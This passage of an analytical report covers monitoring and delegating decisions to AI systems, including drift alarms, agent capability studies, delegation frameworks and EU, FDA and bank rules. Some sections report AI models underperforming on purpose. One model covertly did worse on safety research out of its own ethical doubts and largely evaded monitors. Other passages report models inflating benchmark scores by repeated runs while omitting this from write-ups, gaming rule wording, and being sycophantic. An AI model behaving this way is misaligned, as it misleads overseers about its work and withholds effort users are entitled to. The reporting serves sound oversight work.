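The chain sets the alarm threshold at ln 10,000, or about 9.21. After the change, the score reaches the threshold in about 175 outcomes (9.21 / 0.053), of which about 14 are errors. This takes three and a half days if outcomes arrive without delay.

This threshold also guarantees an average of at least 10,000 decisions, or 200 days, before a false alarm. The guarantee follows from a result that *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves for a related test, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for a change at every possible starting time. CUSUM uses only the starting time with the most evidence. A sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest term, so at the same threshold CUSUM never raises an alarm earlier than Shiryaev-Roberts.

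The guarantee is very conservative here, since the actual average before a false alarm is close to half a million decisions. If the chain can accept a false alarm every 10,000 decisions, it can lower the threshold to about 5.3 and detect the change after about 100 outcomes.

CUSUM works best for the size of change the chain designed it to detect. If the error rate only doubles to 4%, the score still tends to fall, and it passes 9.21 only when errors happen to cluster, which takes about 1,800 decisions on average. Even a score designed for a 4% rate would take nearly 1,200 decisions, because a small increase is hard to tell from chance. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a late truck can cause a dozen stockouts at once.

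### Weighted conformal martingales

To use CUSUM, the chain has to know its normal error rate. Conformal tests avoid this requirement by ranking each new error by size among errors from an earlier period. If nothing has changed, a new error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking.

The test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that new errors will be unusually large. Let p be the new error's position in the ranking, from 0 for the largest to 1 for the smallest. In a simple version, each case multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 − p. An error at the 5% mark multiplies it by 1.45, and one in the middle leaves it unchanged. As long as nothing has changed, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, so the running total is a martingale. The chance that $1 ever grows to $100 is then at most 1%, however long the test runs and however often people check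 it. Thirteen errors in a row at the 5% mark would be enough to reach $100.

The standard test can raise an alarm when a change is harmless. Prinster and colleagues show this with US survey data on medical spending. They changed the mix of people in a way that, if anything, made the model's prediction ranges more reliable, and the test still raised an alarm.

Their weighted version adjusts the ranking to the new mix of cases. If young patients become twice as common, errors from past young patients count twice as much. An alarm then means errors are unusual even for the new mix. A second test, on the inputs alone, helps find the cause. If only the main test goes off, the right answers for familiar cases have probably changed. If both go off, the new cases are probably too different from the old ones for the adjustment to work.

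Prinster and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that directly tests whether the model's prediction ranges miss too often. They set both to allow at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, and measured how many cases each needed to detect a harmful change.

| Data | Weighted conformal test | Earlier method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 |
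| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The advantage nearly disappears under a looser guarantee of one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average. The conformal approach then needed 102, 156 and 143 cases, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for the earlier method. The unweighted conformal test was about as fast as the weighted one throughout, so weighting helps by reducing needless alarms rather than by speeding up detection.

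The weighted test needs outcomes, as CUSUM does. Its guarantee also requires a correct estimate of how the mix has changed, so an alarm may mean only that this estimate is poor.

### Outcomes that arrive late

If the chain finds out only after 60 days whether an order was right, it makes 3,000 decisions before the first outcome from the changed market arrives, and about 175 more before the alarm goes off. At six extra errors per 100, those roughly 3,200 decisions include about 190 extra errors. Lowering the threshold to 5.3 would set off the alarm only about 75 decisions sooner, whereas getting the outcomes in 30 days would set it off 1,500 decisions sooner. When outcomes are this slow, the chain should work on getting them sooner before it refines the test.

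Delays of this length are common. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes took one to three days to become known for patient deterioration, up to two weeks for sepsis, up to a month for the scan-based model and two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* also tested an alarm for a drop of more than 5% in the classifier's precision. The alarm went off shortly after the decline began when outcomes were available instantly, but it never went off during the simulated period when they were delayed by months or years, as is realistic in mental health.

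One remedy is to find an early sign of the outcome. For example, the chain may see within a week that a product is selling at half the expected rate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes a similar method that predicts a loss of accuracy in credit-card fraud detection from signals already available. However, that method works month by month, which is too coarse for decisions managers make daily or weekly. An early sign can also become unreliable, so the chain still has to compare it with the final outcomes when they arrive.

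### Decisions that hide their own errors

Some outcomes are misleading even when they arrive quickly, because the decision has changed them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, the drop doesn't happen, and the correct warning looks like a false alarm. If 100 patients each have a 40% risk and treatment halves it, about 20 have the drop instead of 40. A model that correctly estimated each patient's risk without treatment then appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two.

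The same thing happens to a reordering system that predicts a shortage and orders extra stock. An error alarm may go off because the system prevented the shortage it predicted. The alarm may also fail to go off when the system gets worse, if the staff's responses hide the new mistakes.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Staff offer a follow-up appointment to patients at high risk. The appointments prevent some returns, so the share of high-risk predictions that come true looks too low. The share of low-risk predictions that come true looks too high.

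Steady accuracy can also hide harm. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die whatever doctors do, so doctors stop treating them and they die. The model has harmed those patients, yet its predictions look excellent. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can do this kind of harm and still rank patients well. It also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed any outcomes, so it was useless for making decisions.

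Several models in one hospital can affect each other's results. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on simulations in which a model that predicts deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after the hospital used a model that predicts kidney injury. In another simulation, two models used together each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Models trained on the resulting data did worse than the original.

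When a system rejects a case, there may be no outcome to measure, as with products that buyers drop and defendants whom judges detain. If a bank's system starts rejecting good applicants, the record of its approved loans can look as good as before. Doctors have long known a version of this problem called verification bias, which Feng and colleagues mention. Patients with a negative test result often don't get the biopsy that would show whether the test was right.

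### Held-out cases and random review

An organisation can observe outcomes that the system hasn't influenced by withholding its advice in some cases. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for retraining risk scores, using the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. Some patients receive care that the score doesn't guide, so their outcomes show what happens without it.

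Held-out patients lose whatever benefit the score offers, but if the group is too small, the updated score will be poor for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen group size, the total loss from these two effects grows no faster than N^(2/3) for a population of N. The limit on the loss is therefore only 100 times as high for a population 1,000 times as large, so the loss per person is much smaller for a national health service than for one clinic.

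A second remedy is to randomize some actions. Feng and colleagues simulated a hospital that randomly assigned follow-up appointments, with better odds for patients the model rated high-risk. Each patient then counts in inverse proportion to their chance of receiving the care they got. For example, a patient who had a 20% chance of going without an appointment, and went without one, counts as five.

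They compared random assignment with ordinary records in 12 simulated settings, with a sudden change after the 500th patient. Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, but slowed it down when the change affected patients without them. Most patients normally had no appointment, so ordinary records already held plenty of information about that group. A naive alarm, which ignored the effect of the appointments, was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest. It was fast partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when the hospital started using the model, before anything had gone wrong.

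The best method in these simulations checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients. It worked about as well with ordinary records as it did when care was assigned at random. A hospital might therefore not need to randomise care, as long as its records include everything that influences both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes, which is hard to verify.

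When people can judge decisions directly, an organisation can have them review a random sample. Hospitals normally compare a radiologist's reports with those of colleagues, but that check disappears when an AI system reports on X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the system has called normal.

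Reviewing a smaller share of decisions delays the alarm. If the filter chain reviews one decision in 20, it gets 2.5 outcomes a day, so collecting the 175 that the CUSUM test needs takes 70 days. By then the system has made about 210 extra errors. Reviewing one decision in five cuts this to about 18 days and 53 extra errors. At ten minutes per review, that raises the daily review time from 25 minutes to 100. The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right, but radiologists and buyers make mistakes.

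### New options and changed goals

All error alarms measure only how well a system chooses among the options it has, by the standard it was given, and more data cannot remove this limit. In Simon's terms, they cover the choice phase but not intelligence, where someone notices that a different decision is needed, or design, where someone finds new options.

Suppose a new supplier starts to offer the same filters for less, with delivery in two days. The chain's system keeps ordering the right quantities from the old supplier, so its error rate stays at 2%. If the new supplier would save $2 an order, the chain loses $100 a day, and none of that loss is recorded as an error. The alarm would also fail to go off after a change of goal, such as the shop's new role as an emergency supplier, because it would still count errors by the old standard, which treats a stockout and a badly overstocked shelf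 as equally bad.

A new option shows up in a model's prediction errors if people have already adopted it and it changes the outcome that the alarm measures. *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* describes an example from IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease. After doctors began using new drugs, patients did better, and an established risk calculator overestimated their risk of kidney decline. The calculator's users could measure this error without knowing about the drugs. If doctors had ignored the drugs, the predictions would have stayed accurate while patients missed out on better treatment.

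The best evidence that human review can fill this gap comes from the Mayo Clinic. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team there monitors 17 algorithms that process medical images, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team uses automatic alerts and weekly charts, and it reviews each algorithm every year, including comments from users.

In one case, a chart showed that the weekly count of runs for an algorithm that outlines the prostate had fallen to zero. The team asked the clinician who had requested the algorithm and learned that changes to the hospital's technical systems had cut off its supply of images. The clinician also mentioned that another suitable model was already in use elsewhere in the clinic, so the team retired the old one.

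Users also told the team about needs that they could not have found by counting errors. One algorithm combined two kinds of scan. Users found it very helpful but wanted it to handle more of the radioactive tracers that doctors inject before a scan. Cook and colleagues write that they would not have known this without asking.

A yearly review also explained why an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing. Each time it failed, specialists had to do the work by hand, which took 44 minutes instead of 19. The failures had seemed unrelated, but the review showed that most came from new scanners that produced larger images and thinner slices than the algorithm could handle. The team stopped sending it such images and began to develop a new model.

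These are a team's accounts of its own work, without a comparison group, and they don't show how many new options or changed needs the reviews missed. Staff at the Mayo Clinic also still look at the algorithms' results, whereas under full delegation nobody would be using the results day to day, so a reviewer would have fewer colleagues to ask. Many organisations do much less. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring of AI in radiology often consists of informal comments, occasional audits and reports of harm. Even a good yearly review is slow, because new options can appear at any time and will have been available for six months, on average, before the review finds them.

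## What current AI can do with unstructured problems, and how users delegate to it

Alarms and reviews check existing delegations. For deciding what to delegate in the first place, the traditional advice is to give structured problems to machines and unstructured ones to people. That made sense when computers could only follow written procedures. Current AI agents (language models that can search the web, write programs and run them) often don't need a written procedure, so the old rule may draw the line between human and machine work in the wrong place.

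### Open problems in mathematics and calculations in physics

Nobody has a procedure for solving open problems in mathematics, but AI agents have solved several. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions the "dying percolation conjecture" and the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

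In Simon's terms, such a problem is only partly unstructured. Mathematicians have already completed the intelligence phase by stating the problem. In the choice phase, a program can check a proof line by line if the proof is written in a formal language. Only the design phase, inventing the proof, has no known procedure, and the AI takes over this phase.

Most AI attempts still fail. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. A low success rate matters little if checking is cheap. Suppose an attempt costs $3 and one in ten succeeds. If a program checks each answer for free, a correct answer costs $30 on average. If an expert has to check each answer, using $500 of working time, a correct answer costs $5,030 on average.

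In physics, the success rate was much higher. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished calculations that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right, and GLM 5.3, the weakest of the five agents, got 21. GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest, a failure very similar to the knock-on errors in the model by Yan and colleagues.

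These calculations mostly apply known techniques to a new case, so the old rule would have predicted that a machine could do them. The mathematics results are stronger evidence against the rule because AI succeeded where no procedure existed.

Both kinds of problem had a clear statement and a checkable answer. The one calculation that no agent solved was less clearly stated. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution depended on reading some terms in the question loosely. Chandra and colleagues included it because researchers often have to work from slightly imprecise data. They also report, from their own experience rather than a measurement, that agents have poor taste in choosing problems and are not good at switching to a related, easier one when they get stuck.

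### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on problems without a checkable answer. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus computing time for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

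The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents made poor decisions about what to do next. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the basic design of the research, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

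Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one question with a different model and different software produced similar failures. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed.

### Whether clarity and checkability predict success

The table sets these results beside others from 2026. The middle columns are rough judgements, since few tasks are completely clear or completely checkable.

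| Task | Clear statement? | Checkable answer? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics calculations | Yes | Yes | 49 of 50 correct |
| Open mathematics problems | Yes | Yes | Solutions or progress on about 9% |
| Winning a strategy video game | Yes | Yes | Over 90% of runs at base difficulty |
| Inventing a better training method | Yes | Partly, by a noisy score | 15% of the human method's gain |
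| A research group's regular work | Partly | By human judgement | 65% average score |
| Open research questions | Partly | By expert judgement | Both papers rejected |

How routine a task is for people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it well. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best models went from struggling with the game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs within six months. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on 11 of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch's staff do this work regularly, but the best two models averaged only 65% by the standards Epoch applies to people.

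A likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, which is easy to produce for a proof or a program but hard for a choice of research topic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no such acceleration on a machine-learning benchmark that models attempt without external tools, although the data were limited. Recent training has not focused on that setup. An organisation therefore cannot assume that AI is good at a clear, checkable task if developers have had little reason to train for it.

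The clearest counterexample is the search for a better training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU hours to invent a method that would beat a strong baseline. Neither model had seen a recent human method that did so. Adjusted for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's did not improve performance. Newer models that knew the human method still did not match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

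Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above its true average. The models' transcripts show that they recognised the problem, but Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* similarly reports that the model set a record on another well-defined task, training an image classifier as fast as possible, but also exploited the literal wording of the rules.

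AI agents also do poorly on some programming tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). People can normally test software, so how easy the work is to check doesn't fully explain this result.

The check can also be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers as errors, then found that the experts' solutions were wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in its field. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that a correct number does not prove that the argument behind it is valid. This matters if an organisation wants to reuse the argument where it can't check the number.

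Overall, how clear and checkable a task is predicts AI's success better than how routine it is, but the decision to delegate also depends on when the result can be checked. A mathematician can discard a failed proof without harm, while the filter shop learns whether an order was right only after the filters have arrived and the customers have or haven't come. The shop could safely let an agent search for a supplier who can deliver 300 filters by Friday for under $3,000, even if nobody has done such a search before, because the buyer can confirm the offer before paying. An agent can also give a fluent answer about whether the shop should still be selling filters in five years, but the buyer can't check that answer in time.

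### How performance falls on messier tasks

The nonprofit METR measures what AI can do by how long the same tasks take people. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, it succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success, which much office work lacks.

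In 2025, METR scored many of its tasks on 16 features of messiness, including whether the environment changes during the task, whether mistakes are irreversible and whether the instructions leave out how the result will be scored. After accounting for task length, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each additional feature. Models improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks. But no task had more than eight of the features, and METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

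METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two results on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

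Company records also show weaker results on real work. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's tasks. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios reflect more than messiness, because Naam inferred the METR figures from other benchmark scores and each company chose its own tasks and standard of success.

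An organisation worried about drift would also want to know whether an agent notices when its understanding of a problem is wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test of this in his newsletter. An agent has to work out the thermal properties of an unknown material using a few experiments and a simulator. The researchers sometimes make the simulator wrong without telling the agent, for example by leaving out a glued joint that the real sample has. When the simulator lacked real physics in this way, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The strongest AI models can therefore sometimes question the description of a problem they were given, which a fixed reordering rule cannot do. However, they could run new experiments to check the simulator, and a shop can't repeat last week's sales under different conditions.

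### How much autonomy users give agents

Usage records show what people let agents do, which capability tests don't measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest published record, covering Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%.

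Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work an agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users. The two trends are compatible because someone who approves every step can stop a mistake by refusing permission, whereas someone who has delegated the steps has to watch and interrupt. On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels, these users moved from approver towards observer. A company that tracked interruptions as a sign of drift would have seen the rate nearly double without the agent getting worse.

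People can intervene less often when the agent is better. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The agent also limited its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Like other forms of deferral, this fails when the agent is confidently wrong, because it won't ask.

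We can't tell from these records whether users gave the agent the right amount of autonomy. People who had a bad experience may have stopped long before their 750th session, and those who stayed may have given it different work. Mistakes are also unusually easy to catch and undo in programming, because programmers can test code and restore an earlier version. In a separate sample of agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, Claude classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible. Programmers' habits are not a reliable guide for a buyer ordering perishable goods.

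At OpenAI, the division of work between people and agents matches the test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Researchers often run several agents at once, and Udinmwen reports that some spend up to $23,000 a day on them. At that volume, nobody can read everything the agents do.

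### The MIT CISR matrix of ambiguity and risk

Managers who want a simple rule can use the matrix in *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research. It sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and by risk, meaning how damaging and hard to reverse a mistake would be.

| | Low risk | High risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
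| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, while a person watches for patterns | Consequential: automate within strict limits, while people handle exceptions |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: let staff experiment with AI and judge its output | Strategic: people lead, and AI supplies analysis |

The examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company that runs more than 50 agents. Sorting customers into groups for a marketing campaign is routine. Letting an agent upgrade a customer's plan is consequential, and the company insists that the agent must never get a price wrong. Coming up with ideas for a campaign is exploratory. Balancing demand and capacity in the network is strategic, because it requires trading off cost against reliability.

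The risk axis improves on the 1971 grid, which sorted decisions by structure and managerial level. It also shows how a decision can move from one category to another. Reordering filters is routine for an ordinary shop, becomes consequential when the shop starts to supply a hospital, and becomes strategic if demand then turns erratic. A company can also cause the change itself. One NZ's marketing teams are developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which MIT CISR describes as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions.

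However, the matrix is based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Interviews can show how managers think about a decision and which arrangements they have tried, but nobody compared companies that follow the matrix with companies that don't, so the interviews can't establish that following it leads to better decisions. Executives may also not know about mistakes made lower in the company, and may prefer to talk about successes. One NZ's agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the answers were right.

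The matrix also leaves out how easily users can check the AI's answer. Predicting next year's demand for a new filter is a clear problem with a single right answer, but a company that acts on an AI's forecast can't tell whether it was accurate until the year is over.

### Adaptive delegation and delegation envelopes

Two proposals from 2026 specify how an agent's authority should work from one action to the next. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a delegation envelope, a set of actions that an institution has authorised in advance. An action is inside the envelope only if it fits the task, rests on admissible evidence, follows a permitted method, and is within the agent's authority.

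In one example, an agent has to rebook a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra fare is at most $200. Its information on available flights must be less than 15 minutes old. If the extra fare is close to the limit, it has to ask first, and it has to hand international trips to a person.

Because the agent often can't be certain that an action meets the conditions, Armesto and Kolb let the required probability rise with the severity of the action. The requirement is stricter than it looks because all four conditions have to hold together. If each has a 95% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 81%, so an agent that needs 90% certainty would have to ask.

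For the filter shop, an envelope might allow orders of up to 400 filters from an approved supplier, at no more than 10% above the last price, based on sales figures less than a day old. If the sales data stop arriving, the agent immediately loses its authority to order, even if nobody has noticed. The envelope limits the damage from concept drift but does not detect it. If a rival opens across the street and halves demand, for example, an order for 300 filters still meets every condition. Ten orders could also meet the conditions individually but together fill the storeroom, so Armesto and Kolb add limits on whole sequences of actions.

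Tomašev and colleagues put more weight on adjusting delegation during the work. They take into account a task's risk, how easily someone can verify it, and how subjective the standard of success is. They also cover chains in which one agent delegates to another, where they worry that each agent will carry out any instruction that doesn't break a rule, so a small misunderstanding at the start passes all the way down. They want agents that can recognise an ambiguous request and challenge it or ask a person to confirm it.

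Staff can inspect a fixed envelope before an agent acts and check afterwards whether the agent stayed inside it, but the people who write it can include only the conditions they thought of. An adaptive scheme can respond to something new, but only if the system or its supervisor recognises that conditions have changed, and its decisions are harder to predict. An organisation could combine the two by letting an adaptive scheme reduce an agent's freedom inside a fixed envelope, but never extend it.

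Neither proposal has evidence from outcomes. Armesto and Kolb call theirs a conceptual framework and hypothesize that clarifying an unclear task helps more than giving the agent extra time to think. Kirgis and colleagues did not test that hypothesis, but their results fit it loosely, since their agents had budget left over.

### When the AI system itself changes

The discussion so far has been about AI systems that stay the same while the world around them changes. An organisation that rents its AI also has to consider the reverse, because the developer can replace the model while the organisation's customers, suppliers and goals stay the same.

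On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to restore the previous version three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. As in the marketing experiments by Lilien and colleagues, users' satisfaction was weak evidence that the advice was good.

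A system's behaviour can change even if its name and version don't. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, one of these faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

An AI's performance can also drop on just one subject. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when framed as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work, and it grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

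OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. An overall average would hardly have shown it either, because if safety research made up 5% of the workload, the average completion rate would have fallen only from 16% to 15.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size by comparing subjects directly, an organisation would need about 490 independent graded items on each. It would also have to guess which subject to check. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

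An organisation can tell a change in the AI system from a change in the world by running each new version on the same old cases. If the filter shop's new agent does worse than its predecessor on last year's orders, a change in the market can't be the reason. The comparison covers only the products and situations in those cases, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently on live orders.

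## Rules and procedures for review, suspension and return

Regulators have written much more about what should happen when an AI system changes than about what should happen when the world changes around it. This is true of the European Union's AI Act and of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) plans for future changes to medical AI. US guidance to banks does cover changes in the world, but banks don't have to follow it.

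### Suspension under the EU AI Act

The Act's main duties concern high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. These duties are unlikely to apply to a shop that uses AI to reorder water filters, but the shop could still adopt them voluntarily.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires the provider of a system (the company that puts it on the market) to design it so that people can spot unexpected performance, override an output and stop the system. Under *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must monitor it and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As far as the organisation controls the input data, it must keep them relevant and representative, which should help against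 covariate shift. If it has reason to think that even proper use may create a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend the system.

*Article 79* covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a system that just loses money can stay in use. It lets national authorities order a provider to correct a non-compliant system or take it off the market within at most 15 working days. *Article 72* requires providers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and *Article 20* requires them to correct, disable or recall a system they have reason to think breaks the rules.

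These duties determine who monitors a system and who can stop it. They don't require the user to have a replacement ready, and Article 26 sets no test for restarting the system. A hospital could suspend a model in March and restart it in May without a new trial, if it no longer had reason to think the model posed a risk.

The Act is stricter when someone changes the system. Before sale, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", and Recital 128 lists changes to the software architecture and intended purpose as examples. Changes from continued learning are exempt if the provider planned them and included them in the original assessment. Neither provision lists a change in the environment.

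CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes how a system can get worse without anyone modifying it. (CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.) In its example, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards, with tighter alarm limits for patients rated high-risk. The vendor of the rating system then recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. Suppose this reduces the number of patients rated high-risk from 40 to 25 out of 200. The monitoring system's alarms become less sensitive for the other 15. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but no new assessment follows automatically.

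CERRE also imagines a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs and later uses it for every job it advertises. Whether this is a substantial modification is unclear, and the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026. If a recession led experienced managers to apply for the entry-level jobs, the tool would also have to rank unfamiliar kinds of applicants, but there would be no modification to assess.

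The duties on oversight, correction and suspension haven't taken effect, so there is no record of compliance with them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They will cover a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly. An employer could install a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it unaltered for ten years without coming under these duties, however much the job market changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

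### Approved changes to medical AI

The FDA's "predetermined change control plans" deal with repairing a model. A manufacturer that expects to update an AI-enabled device can include such a plan in its original application. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, says the plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how they will be developed, validated and implemented, and assess their impact. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

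The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. Ropes & Gray (2024) reported on the first final version, from December 2024. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

These plans make the manufacturer commit to a test before it has a new version to defend, which is worth copying. A plan that covers retraining could also get a corrected model to hospitals sooner when a disease starts to look different, as sepsis did in the pandemic. But the plan only authorises the manufacturer to change the device. The hospital and other rules, such as those on recalls, determine whether it should stop using the old version in the meantime and what its doctors should do instead. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether devices with a plan stay accurate for longer than devices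 without one.

### US bank guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that one of the policies in Dixon's simulations imitated. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) comes closest of these texts to addressing drift. It describes monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected after changes in products, clients, data or market conditions. If the model doesn't, the bank may adjust it, rebuild it or add an overlay, which is a correction on top of the model's output. The guidance also says that the experts who challenge a model should be independent and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

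The guidance leaves each bank to set its own policy on who may stop a model, what replaces it and what justifies its return. A bank normally validates a model before first use, but if the need is urgent, it may start using the model before validating it, with limits on use or closer monitoring.

The regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI as too new. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) adds that they rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models. The guidance draws on fifteen years of supervision but contains no figures on how many banks followed the old version or whether it prevented losses.

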